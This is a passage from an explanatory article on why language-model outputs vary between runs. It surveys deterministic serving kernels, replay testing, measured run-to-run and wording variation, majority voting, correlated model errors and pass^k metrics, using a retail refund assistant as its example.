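The simplest method is to process one request at a time, which made the chosen tokens repeat across runs in Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests. But this leaves most of the GPU idle, which is impractical for a busy service. It also doesn't help explain a past answer. If the original request shared a batch with thirty others, rerunning it alone may give the same answer each time, but that answer may differ from the one the customer received.

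Batch-invariant kernels solve both problems, because a request gives the same result alone or in a crowd. Thinking Machines built them by fixing the order of addition in each of the three operations described earlier:

- For normalisation, one core always adds a whole list, even when the batch is so small that other cores have nothing to do.
- For matrix multiplication, the software uses one kernel configuration for every batch size. This ran about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library.
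- For attention, the server first puts stored and new tokens into one continuous layout, then cuts it into blocks of a fixed size.

The attention change uses a fixed block size. A standard kernel might divide 1,000 stored tokens into four blocks of 250. When the text grows to 1,004 tokens, the blocks grow to 251, the boundaries between them move, and the numbers round differently. With a fixed size of 256, the same 1,000 tokens make three full blocks and one of 232. New tokens go into the last block, so the earlier boundaries stay where they are.

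Thinking Machines measured the slowdown from forcing outputs to repeat, using Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, on a single GPU. The company requested 1,000 answers of 90 to 110 tokens through vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program.

| Configuration | Time for 1,000 answers | Compared with the default |
|---|---|---|
| Default vLLM | 26 seconds | 1.0 |
| First deterministic version | 55 seconds | 2.1 |
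| With an improved attention kernel | 42 seconds | 1.6 |

These figures date from September 2025, and Thinking Machines had put little effort into speed. It attributes much of the slowdown to one poorly optimised component, so newer deterministic software may well be slowed less. The test also used short answers on one GPU. A large model spread over several machines has to add up partial results across them, which Thinking Machines did not discuss. A team considering deterministic serving should time it on its own traffic.

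These kernels make the logits repeatable, and reusing a seed repeats the random draws, so a server can repeat an answer exactly even at temperature 1. A new GPU or software version can still change the result.

### Caching and recorded replay

A developer can also make outputs repeat with a response cache, which saves each answer with the request that produced it and returns the saved answer when the same request arrives again. This works with any provider and costs almost nothing. It differs from the prefix caching described earlier, which OpenAI and Anthropic offer as prompt caching, because with prefix caching the model still writes a new answer.

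A response cache suits questions such as "What is your refund policy?", where every customer should get the same reply. It works badly for refund decisions because each request includes a different order, amount and date, so an exact match almost never occurs. If the retailer compared only the customer's words, two people who both wrote "I want a refund" would get the same decision, even if one received her order three days ago and the other two months ago. If the cache stored a wrong refusal that would have come up in only a quarter of runs, every matching request would get that refusal until somebody cleared it. The retailer would also have to clear the cache whenever the policy changed.

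Recorded replay applies the same idea to testing. The team saves everything the model and the tools returned during a real conversation, then reruns the harness with the recordings in place of the live services. For example, if the model's recorded output is an instruction to refund $40 and the recorded payment service times out before confirming, the team can check that the harness sends the refund request only once. The test is fast and repeats exactly, so if it fails after a code change, that change is almost certainly the cause.

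But replay cannot test the model. If the team rewrites the prompt, the recording still contains the answer to the old one, so the test passes even if the new prompt would make the model refuse every customer. Replay also fails when the new code makes a tool call that the old code never made, because no reply was recorded for it.

### When exact repetition is worth paying for

Debugging benefits most from repeatable outputs. A fault that appears in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 runs, so 20 clean runs after an attempted fix are weak evidence that it worked. If runs repeat exactly, the developer can trigger the fault every time, change one thing and see whether the fault disappears. Reproducing a customer's failure this way requires the production server itself to use batch-invariant kernels, which add overhead to every request.

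**Audits** often don't require repeatable outputs. If a customer disputes a refusal, the retailer has to show what the assistant received, which tools it called and what it replied, which it can do with a complete log. Generating the answer again would only show what the system does today. Exact repetition is useful when an auditor doesn't trust the log and wants to confirm that the stated model produces the recorded output from the stated input.

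**Reinforcement learning** is the case for which Thinking Machines gives experimental evidence. In this kind of training, a model produces many attempts, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Usually one program generates the attempts and another does the training. If the two programs round numbers differently, the model being trained differs slightly from the one that made the attempts.

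Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems in three ways. Without a correction for the mismatch between the two programs' probabilities, the model's scores collapsed partway through. With a standard statistical correction, training ran smoothly, though the probabilities still differed slightly. With identical arithmetic in both programs, the probabilities matched exactly throughout, and training ran smoothly without the correction.

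Forcing identical outputs probably isn't worthwhile for the refund assistant. Customers don't mind if the wording varies, and the retailer mainly wants the same facts to lead to the same decision. It can mostly achieve this by having ordinary code make the decision. The code can count the days since delivery and compare the amount with $100, and it will give the same answer every time. The model would then only have to work out which order the customer means and write the reply. OpenAI's Structured Outputs setting helps pass information from the model to the code by forcing the model's output into a format that the developer defines, such as an order number and a reason chosen from a list. The model still fills in the content, so it could pick the wrong order.

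## How much do results change from one run to the next?

Customers of a commercial service can't make it give the same answer every time, so they need to know how much its answers vary. The refund assistant may change only its wording from one run to the next, which does little harm. It may also make different decisions on the same request or get different scores on the same test. Researchers have measured all three kinds of variation, and decisions usually vary much more than scores.

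### Identical text, identical answers and similar scores

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, asked five commercially hosted models the same questions ten times. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and three open models hosted by Together (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B). They set the temperature to zero, left top_p at one and fixed the seed. The questions came from eight multiple-choice sets of 100 to 282 questions, four from MMLU and four from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles.

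For each set, they counted how often all ten texts matched character for character and how often all ten final answers matched, whatever the wording. The table shows some results for prompts that included a few worked examples.

| Model | Question set | Same text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Navigation puzzles | 46.0% | 99.6% | 98.8% |
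| GPT-4o | College mathematics | 0% | 50.0% | 69.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | College mathematics | 76.0% | 89.0% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | College mathematics | 0% | 25.0% | 54.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | College mathematics | 0% | 7.0% | 31.5% |

On the navigation puzzles, GPT-4o's wording changed from run to run on more than half the questions, but its answer almost never changed. In college mathematics, it gave the same answer every time on only half the questions.

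Scores for whole runs varied less. On some sets, the best and worst of the ten runs were 5 to 15 percentage points apart. The paper's abstract also gives a gap of up to 70%, but that gap is between two scores calculated from all ten runs together, not between single runs. For example, Mixtral would score 75% in college mathematics if a question counted as correct when any of the ten runs got it right. It would score 3% if all ten had to be right, and no single run scored near either figure.

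A score can stay fairly steady even when the answers change, because the changes partly cancel out. Suppose the retailer tests its assistant on 100 refund requests. The assistant always gets 80 right and gets each of the other 20, which are borderline cases, right half the time. Its average score is 90%. The standard deviation, which is the typical distance between one run's score and the average, is the square root of 20 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 2.2 points. Most runs will score between 86% and 94%, but two runs will have different results on about ten of the borderline requests, on average.

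Atil and colleagues also found that longer answers were less stable. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs, without the techniques that services use to speed models up, its output repeated exactly. On the hosted service, the same model gave ten matching answers on only 22% of the college mathematics questions. This fits the explanation that the variation comes from how busy servers process requests together.

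The experiment dates from February 2025, and providers have since replaced all five models with stronger ones. The percentages probably don't apply to newer models, and nobody can repeat the test on recent models that don't allow a temperature of zero.

### Hardware and numerical precision

In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four open models on their own machines and compared 12 configurations, which differed in batch size, number of GPUs and type of GPU. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and two were reasoning models. The team tested them on two sets of mathematics problems and three sets of programming problems.

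Even at temperature zero, changing only the configuration changed one reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9% and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens when it ran in the bf16 number format. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, more than 90% of the model's bf16 answers diverged at some point between configurations, compared with 2.2% in the more precise fp32 format.

Switching to fp32 doubles both memory use and computing time. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) in bf16 and converts them to fp32 piece by piece, just before each multiplication. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged, and the model used 34% less memory than with fp32 throughout. LayerCast still does the arithmetic in fp32, so it mainly saves memory. A company has to run the model itself to use this method.

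The 9% figure is an extreme case. When Yuan and colleagues drew answers at random and averaged four attempts at each of the 500 problems, accuracy in bf16 had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.6 points across six configurations. On an exam of 30 problems, where one answer is worth 3.3 points, the standard deviation was 0.6 to 1.7 points even with 16 attempts at each problem. They caution that much larger models may behave differently.

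### Small models and short answers

*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, by researchers at IBM, measures variation at temperatures above zero, where most systems run. The researchers asked each model the same multiple-choice questions ten times at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. They counted a model as consistent on a question if at least nine of the ten answers matched.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 79% of questions consistently at temperature 0.3 and 50% at 1.0. Its average accuracy fell by only 2.9 points, and at each temperature the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was less than half a point. Models with around 70 billion parameters were much more consistent. Llama-3.3-70B answered 98% of questions consistently at 0.3 and 94% at 1.0, with no change in average accuracy. Low consistency may therefore be mostly a problem of small models, although the researchers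 tested only three larger ones.

Mixtral-8x7B was consistent on 98% of questions in this study, even at temperature 1.0. Atil and colleagues, however, got ten matching answers from it on only 7% of the college mathematics questions at temperature zero. The questions and servers differed, but the length of the answers probably matters too. The IBM software usually stopped the model after three tokens, just enough to name its choice, so two runs had little chance to diverge. The IBM figures therefore probably understate how much a model varies when it reasons before it answers, as the refund assistant might on a difficult case.

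### Background temperature

Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, express the variation that remains at temperature zero as a temperature of its own. A model's background temperature is the setting at which an ideal system, free of rounding effects, would vary as much as the real one does at zero. Because conditions on a server change, the definition takes an average over them:

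$$T_{\mathrm{bg}} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[T_n(I)\right]$$

Here $I$ stands for the conditions at a given moment, such as batch size, load and hardware, and $T_n(I)$ is the equivalent temperature under those conditions.

No ideal system exists, so Messina and Scotta used SmolLM3-3B as a stand-in, a small model that ran on their own machine and repeated its answers exactly at temperature zero. They asked it 200 questions, 32 times each, at temperatures from 0 to 1, and cut every answer off at 32 tokens. They recorded the share of identical answers to each question, which gave them a profile of variation for each temperature. They then asked GPT-4.1 nano the same questions 100 times each at temperature zero and found that its profile was closest to the stand-in's at 0.05. A second stand-in, Llama-3.2-3B, gave 0.10, and they reported the average of the two.

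| Model tested at temperature zero | Estimate from SmolLM3-3B | Estimate from Llama-3.2-3B | Background temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Amazon) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini (Microsoft) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4.1 nano (Microsoft) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 |

A background temperature of 0.05 matters only when the top tokens have nearly equal logits. If "approved" and "denied" are the only candidates and "approved" leads by a full logit, the chance of "denied" at that temperature is about two in a billion. If the lead is only 0.02, the chance is 40%.

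These numbers are rough because the choice of stand-in doubled the estimate for GPT-4.1 nano, and the other three models answered only 30 questions each. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same answer all 100 times to every question, but no answer was longer than 32 tokens. A hidden response cache would also produce identical answers, which is partly why the IBM researchers avoided commercial services. All four models are now old. The figures are most useful for comparing services, or tracking one service from month to month, using the same questions and stand-in.

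### Agents

Agents have more chances to diverge because they produce many outputs in a row and react to the results of their own actions. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported bug in a real software project and automated tests check the fix. They ran three open models in two harnesses, at each model's recommended temperature and at zero. They ran every combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The table gives the average score and the standard deviation between runs.

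| Model and harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

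Over ten runs with the same settings, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't make scores steadier for any combination of model and harness, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other. Changing the harness had a larger effect than rerunning or changing the temperature, as Devstral-2 scored almost 29 points higher in nano-agent than in R2E-Gym.

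Temperature zero did not help, perhaps because runs still diverged very early. With DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, two runs typically first differed at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at zero. In one pair of runs at zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the fault.

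As with single answers, an agent's average score can stay steady while its results on individual tasks change a lot. In *SWE-agent* (2024), six runs of a GPT-4 agent all scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, but the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks in at least one run. Later studies of stronger models show the same pattern. *WatchPoint* (2026) compares pairs of runs by the same web-development agent at temperature zero. With the model M2.7, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail, and with GLM-5, 12.7% did. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of a coding agent built on GLM-5.1, whose overall score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 100. Of its 32 test scenarios, the agent passed 15 in every run, failed one in every run, and passed the other 16 in only some runs.

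An agent can fail a task in one run and come much closer to completing it in another. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business software that the testers reset to the same state before each run, yet one model's score on one task still ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve on published machine-learning results. Its gains from routine engineering were similar from run to run, but the gain on one benchmark depended on a different approach to training, which the agent found in only two of four runs.

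### Infrastructure noise

Scores also depend on the computers that run the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which agents write programs, install software and run tests. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six configurations, from a strict limit at the recommended amount to no limit.

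Agents scored 6 points higher with no resource limit than under the strictest one. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of tasks to fail under the strictest limit, compared with 0.5% with no limit, because the system shut down any task that briefly exceeded its allowance. Raising the limit to three times the recommendation cut these errors to 2.1%, but the change in the score was small enough to be chance, because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the score rose faster than the errors fell, because the extra memory let agents succeed with approaches that would otherwise have crashed, such as installing a large set of data-analysis tools instead of writing the mathematics themselves.

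Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten runs each. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that scores changed with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, but they did not measure this.

Unlike the variation between identical runs, this kind of noise doesn't show up when you repeat the test on the same machines. A hundred runs under the strict limit would give a precise average that is still several points lower than the same agent would score elsewhere. The refund assistant could have the same problem if slow order lookups timed out after two seconds in the retailer's test system and after ten in the live one.

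### Comparing the noise with the gaps on leaderboards

Anthropic notes that the top entries on coding leaderboards are often only a few points apart, and advises readers to be sceptical of gaps below 3 points unless the test configurations match. Bjarnason and colleagues give the same warning about papers that claim improvements of 2 or 3 points based on single runs. Each source of variation below can produce a gap of that size.

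| What changed | Who measured it | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, ten runs of hosted models at temperature zero | Atil and colleagues | Up to 15 points between best and worst run |
| Batch size and GPUs, in bf16 | Yuan and colleagues | Up to 9% |
| Nothing, ten runs of coding agents | Bjarnason and colleagues | 2.2 to 6.0 points between best and worst run |
| Memory and processor limits, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Anthropic | 6 points |
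| Memory limit, SWE-bench | Anthropic | 1.54 points |

The largest figures come from old or small models. The agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved between 16% and 64% of their tasks. A stronger agent may vary less, because tasks that it almost always solves add little variation. More recent tests still find run-to-run variation similar in size to the gaps between leaderboard scores.

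*DecoyCount* (2026), which tests how well models count objects in images, used three runs per model and condition and found a standard deviation of 0.70 points overall. GPT-6 Astra varied least and Kimi K3 most. From this figure, the paper calculates how far apart two single runs must be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation:

$$1.96 \times \sigma \times \sqrt{2}$$

$\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The square root of two appears because both runs vary, and the factor 1.96 covers 95% of the differences that chance would produce. The result is 1.93 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the middle of the range that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, two single runs would have to differ by about 4.2 points to exceed that 95% range.

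Other 2026 tests found similar or larger variation. In *LED-BENCH* (2026), which asks questions about engineering drawings, the standard deviations of eleven models' scores over three runs ranged from 0.31 to 3.03 points. *GateTruth* (2026) repeated 60 circuit-design tasks three times and found standard deviations of 0.73 points for Anthropic's Haiku model, 1.85 for Opus and 2.53 for Sonnet. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so these differences between models could be due to chance.

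*HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how well models operate particle physics software, found less variation. Ten models on local servers each took the tests five times, and their average scores typically had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points out of 100. But the number of tasks a model passed differed by up to three between runs, or 11% of the 28 tasks in the main set. The paper therefore warns against ranking models that are only one or two passes apart.

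### When only the resample changes

A ranking can also depend on which test cases the evaluator chose. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, checked one of his own studies for this. He had asked eight open models to list the parts of each prompt, such as rules and conditions, several times, and ranked the models by how much each one's lists for the same prompt overlapped.

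To check the ranking, Sarkar drew a new set of prompts at random from the originals, allowing repeats, and ranked the models again from their stored outputs. He did this 10,000 times. The last-place model kept its place in 99% of the resamples and the second-to-last in 86%. The top two each kept their places in only 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. Sarkar could therefore identify the worst model but not the best, which is unsurprising because the study used only 22 prompts and the top model had completed three.

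Sarkar's results also depended on how he combined his data. He had tested some prompts more than once and had to choose which results to keep. Under one reasonable rule, models listed exactly the same parts every time in 28% of cases, and under another, in 20.5%.

An earlier version of the study also reported that models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu, were inaccessible. He has withdrawn that finding. He now thinks it's more likely that his software treated any reply that took longer than 60 seconds as a failed connection, since reasoning models are often slow. The provider has since retired the models, so he can't confirm the cause.

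## Would identical outputs make a system reliable?

If the retailer ran its own model on batch-invariant software at temperature zero, the same request would always get an identical answer. The assistant would still make mistakes, though, and customers would still write in their own words.

### Freezing the answers also freezes the errors

If the assistant decides each of 100 borderline refund requests correctly in 70% of runs, 30 customers get a wrong decision on average, but anyone who writes again has a 70% chance of a right one. If the retailer fixes the random draws with a seed, about 30 customers still get a wrong decision, and they get the same one every time they ask. Greedy decoding can raise or lower the number of errors, and it lowered one coding agent's score in tests by Bjarnason and colleagues.

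Models often repeat their errors even without a fixed seed. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers collected by 53 members of a graduate course, with 50 attempts at each question. About three-quarters of the time, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts at a graduate-level science question, and 48% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate. A few of the questions may have faulty answer keys, but in a smaller test of 48 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was also more consistent than Sonnet 4.6 and less accurate.

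Reasoning makes errors rarer but more repeatable. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, drawing eight answers to each problem. On one mathematics set, two wrong answers to the same problem matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without it, and wrong answers matched more often with reasoning in the other nine comparisons too. Reasoning also cut the share of problems that the models mostly got wrong from 37% to 14%.

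### Customers do not send identical text

Determinism only guarantees the same output for the same input. One customer writes "Refund please, vase broken", and another writes "It was in pieces when I opened the box. Can I get my money back?" The tokens differ, so the logits differ, usually by far more than rounding could cause. At temperature zero, a deterministic system gives each message a fixed answer, but it may approve one refund and refuse the other.

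Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*) changed only the formatting of prompts and saw LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differ by up to 76 points. Researchers first measured this effect on models that are now old.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid grading caused much of the reported sensitivity to wording, because it marked correct answers wrong when they came in an unexpected form. They put questions to seven models in 12 wordings, using greedy decoding. On one set of science questions, Gemma-2's scores had a standard deviation across the wordings of 28 points with the older grading method and about half a point when a model judged the answers.

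The averages were steady across wordings, but many individual answers changed. People checked 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, and only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 wordings. On the graduate-level science questions, the figure was 52%. Some of those changes may come from rounding, but greedy decoding clearly did not stop the wording from affecting the answers.

Newer models can still be sensitive to wording. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on requests for answers of an exact length. A program counted the words, so every answer was graded the same way. The table shows how often nine of the models complied.

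| Wording of the same requirement | Answers of the right length |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words" | 54.9% |
| "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words" | 48.2% |
| "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" | 36.7% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 33.8% |

Chance does not explain these gaps. When Zhan and colleagues ran the first wording twice on 11 models, the scores were 49.5% and 49.2%. Another wording, "Use no word count except N", reversed the ranking of 24.1% of model pairs and moved Sonnet 4.6 above Opus 4.8 into first place. However, counting words is an unusually fragile skill, and a wording that hurts on one task can help on another. When the request was for data in a strict format, the "avoid" wording worked best.

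Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, wrote ten related prompts for each of 541 test cases. Some only rephrased the request, while others added a harmless instruction or changed a detail such as the required length. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but its score fell 18.3%, to about 78%, when it had to pass all ten prompts in a group. An assistant with an independent 97.6% chance of passing each prompt would also pass all ten about 78% of the time, so the drop doesn't mean that GPT-5 did much worse on the new prompts. Its failures were spread over many groups, and a test with one prompt per group would miss most of them.

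The closest evidence for a refund decision comes from *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), in which a small Gemini model labelled 1,000 work tasks as exposed to automation or not. After another model reworded the instructions in three ways, 84.3% to 88.7% of the labels matched the originals. Run-to-run variation may explain some of the mismatches.

Rewording a prompt does not always change a model's average behavior. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), four models chose which of two problems to deal with first, such as a dog or a painting left out in the rain. Rewording 262 of the prompts produced no statistically reliable change in how often each model put the living creature first. The retailer can't assume that wording will or won't matter for its own requests, so it has to test several wordings of each one.

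### Five votes on one refund

A common remedy for varying answers is to ask the model several times and take the most frequent answer, a method called self-consistency or majority voting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that the method's "accuracy improves monotonically" with the number of samples, and cites a rise from 56.5% to 74.4% on school mathematics problems with 40 samples.

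For a yes-or-no decision, this depends on how often a single run is right. If each run is right with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, five votes give the right decision when at least three are right:

$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

For a request with a 70% success rate, the chance of exactly three right votes out of five is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 30.9%. The chance of four is 36.0% and the chance of five is 16.8%, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. For a request with a 30% success rate, the same calculation gives 16.3%.

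| Success rate of one run | Success rate of five votes |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.1% |
| 70% | 83.7% |
| 50% | 50.0% |
| 30% | 16.3% |

Voting makes the model's most common decision on each request more likely to be the final one. If a single run is right 90% of the time on half the retailer's requests and 30% of the time on the other half, its average accuracy is 60%, while the average accuracy of five votes is 57.7%. As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the easy requests and zero on the hard ones. The assistant would then give the same decision on a given request almost every time, but its overall accuracy would fall to about 50%.

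*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured this effect with two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting over 64 samples raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other. But it lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for the first model and 65.7% for the second. The averages still rose because accuracy improved a lot on a minority of questions, by 66 to 70 percentage points in the best cases.

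Taking the most common answer from many runs can give the right result even when the assistant is right in only 30% of them, if its wrong answers are scattered. Suppose it has to work out an amount and spreads its errors evenly over ten wrong amounts. Each wrong amount then appears in 7% of runs, so the right one usually wins a large enough vote. A yes-or-no decision has only one wrong answer, which at the same accuracy would appear in 70% of runs and usually win.

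The size of the majority gives some indication of whether the answer is right. In the example with requests at 90% and 30%, a unanimous vote of five is wrong about 22% of the time, compared with 40% for a single run. The retailer could send split votes to a member of staff, but it should not treat a unanimous vote as proof that the answer is right. In his main study, of GPT-4.1 models, Ding found that agreement predicted correctness only weakly, but that stopping as soon as a consensus formed saved money, using 60% fewer samples with no increase in errors.

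### Different models make the same mistakes

Voting among different models should work better if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using 71 models and multiple-choice exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

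When models make the same errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but nobody could tell from the votes which one that was.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, showed that the share of questions on which every model fails limits the accuracy of any vote or router, a program that picks one model for each question. Across 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, that share was 5.2% on a set of mathematics problems, although it rests on only 17 questions. Across all 455 groups of three drawn from 15 models, a group's vote scored on average 10 points below its best member on hard questions and 2 points below on an easier mix.

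A second model can also act as a check instead of a voter, so that the retailer pays only when both models approve. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which two models both accept the same false claim:

$$FA = p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. If each model approves 10% of invalid refund requests, both approve the same invalid request 1% of the time when their errors are independent, and 4.2% of the time when the correlation is 0.36.

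Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. In the refund example, that would reduce joint errors only to 3.3%, while halving each model's own error rate would reduce them to 2.0%. The measured benefit was even smaller. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. Under a second method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The study tested open models judging fixed claims, so the rates may differ for a refund assistant.

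### When another attempt helps

Retries help most when something other than the model can tell a good attempt from a bad one. If a request succeeds in 30% of runs, five votes succeed 16% of the time. Five attempts with a perfect check succeed 83% of the time, because only one attempt has to be right:

$$1 - 0.7^5 = 0.832$$

Current agents often fail on some runs at tasks they complete on others. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), GPT-5.4 completed 91% of simulated business tasks in at least one of 20 runs, but only 31% in all 20. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 solved 91.3% of the general tasks in *Claw-Eval* (2026) at least once in three attempts, and 75.2% in all three. Dong and colleagues compared three ways to make models follow instructions more dependably, and the best was to generate several answers and use a check to reject bad ones.

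The retailer can write some of these checks in ordinary code, such as confirming that the order exists, that the amount matches it and that nobody has already refunded it. The checks have to run before the payment, since a retry after a payment could send the money twice. Code can't easily check whether a customer's description of a broken vase meets the policy, which is the judgement that most needs checking.

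*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested several ways to correct a majority vote of 16 answers to competition mathematics problems. When the vote was wrong, the 16 answers included the right one only 43% of the time, so choosing among them more carefully could not fix most errors. Asking the same model to reason again changed almost nothing. Another method had the model write and run eight programs, and replaced the voted answer when at least six programs agreed on a different one. This fixed 2.6 errors per 100 questions and introduced none.

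Ma and Zhang also tried adding a second model's answers. This improved some of the weaker models, but never clearly beat the stronger model alone. Chen found a small benefit when the models were about equally good. In one test, combining answers from three different models scored 2.7 points higher on average than combining three answers from the single best model. A retailer with one strong model and one weak one should probably use only the strong one.

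### What repeatability is worth

A system can be reliable without producing identical outputs. On the navigation puzzles that Atil and colleagues used, GPT-4o often changed its wording but almost never its answer. A refund assistant could vary in the same way without harming anyone.

Repeatable outputs are still useful for more than debugging and disputes over past decisions. Fu and colleagues point out that an auditor can compare a service's outputs over time to detect whether the provider has switched to a cheaper version of the model. Ordinary run-to-run variation makes this harder. Customers also have reason to distrust an assistant that refuses a request on Monday and approves it on Tuesday, and those who learn that asking again sometimes works will keep asking.

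Lower variation also matters when a person acts on each answer. A staff member who follows the assistant's recommendation on a refund sees only one run, so a good average over many runs does not protect the customer.

Repeatable failures are easier to find, too. Suppose two assistants are each right 90% of the time on 100 kinds of request. One always fails on the same ten kinds, and the other fails a tenth of the time on every kind. Testing each kind once reveals all ten kinds the first assistant fails on, and the retailer can send those requests to staff. The second assistant would also fail about ten of the tests, but sending those ten kinds to staff would leave it just as likely to fail on the other 90. The first assistant's advantage depends on the tests covering the ways customers write, since a new wording can produce a different answer.

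## What does an average success rate hide?

Two refund assistants each succeed in 75% of runs on the retailer's test. One succeeds three times out of four on each request. The other always succeeds on three quarters of the requests and always fails on the rest. The average hides this difference, but only the second assistant fails predictably enough for the retailer to send the difficult requests to staff.

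### At least once or every time

Two measures separate these assistants. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds. The other, pass^k, is the chance that all k runs succeed. If each run of a task succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the other runs, then for that task

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

The score for a whole test is the average over its tasks.

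| Measure | Erratic assistant | Steady assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 75% | 75% |
| pass@4 | 99.6% | 75% |
| pass^4 | 31.6% | 75% |
| pass^8 | 10.0% | 75% |

Researchers who test code-writing models use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, because a programmer can run automated tests on several attempts and keep one that works. A system handling a customer's refund request gets only one attempt. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k for such tasks, which is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

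The test covers customer service at a fictional shop and a fictional airline, with a language model playing the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can do only one, she prefers whichever saves her the most money. The agent passes only if it makes the single correct change to the shop's database and its replies include two required amounts. The agent ran at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so the customer's wording changed from run to run.

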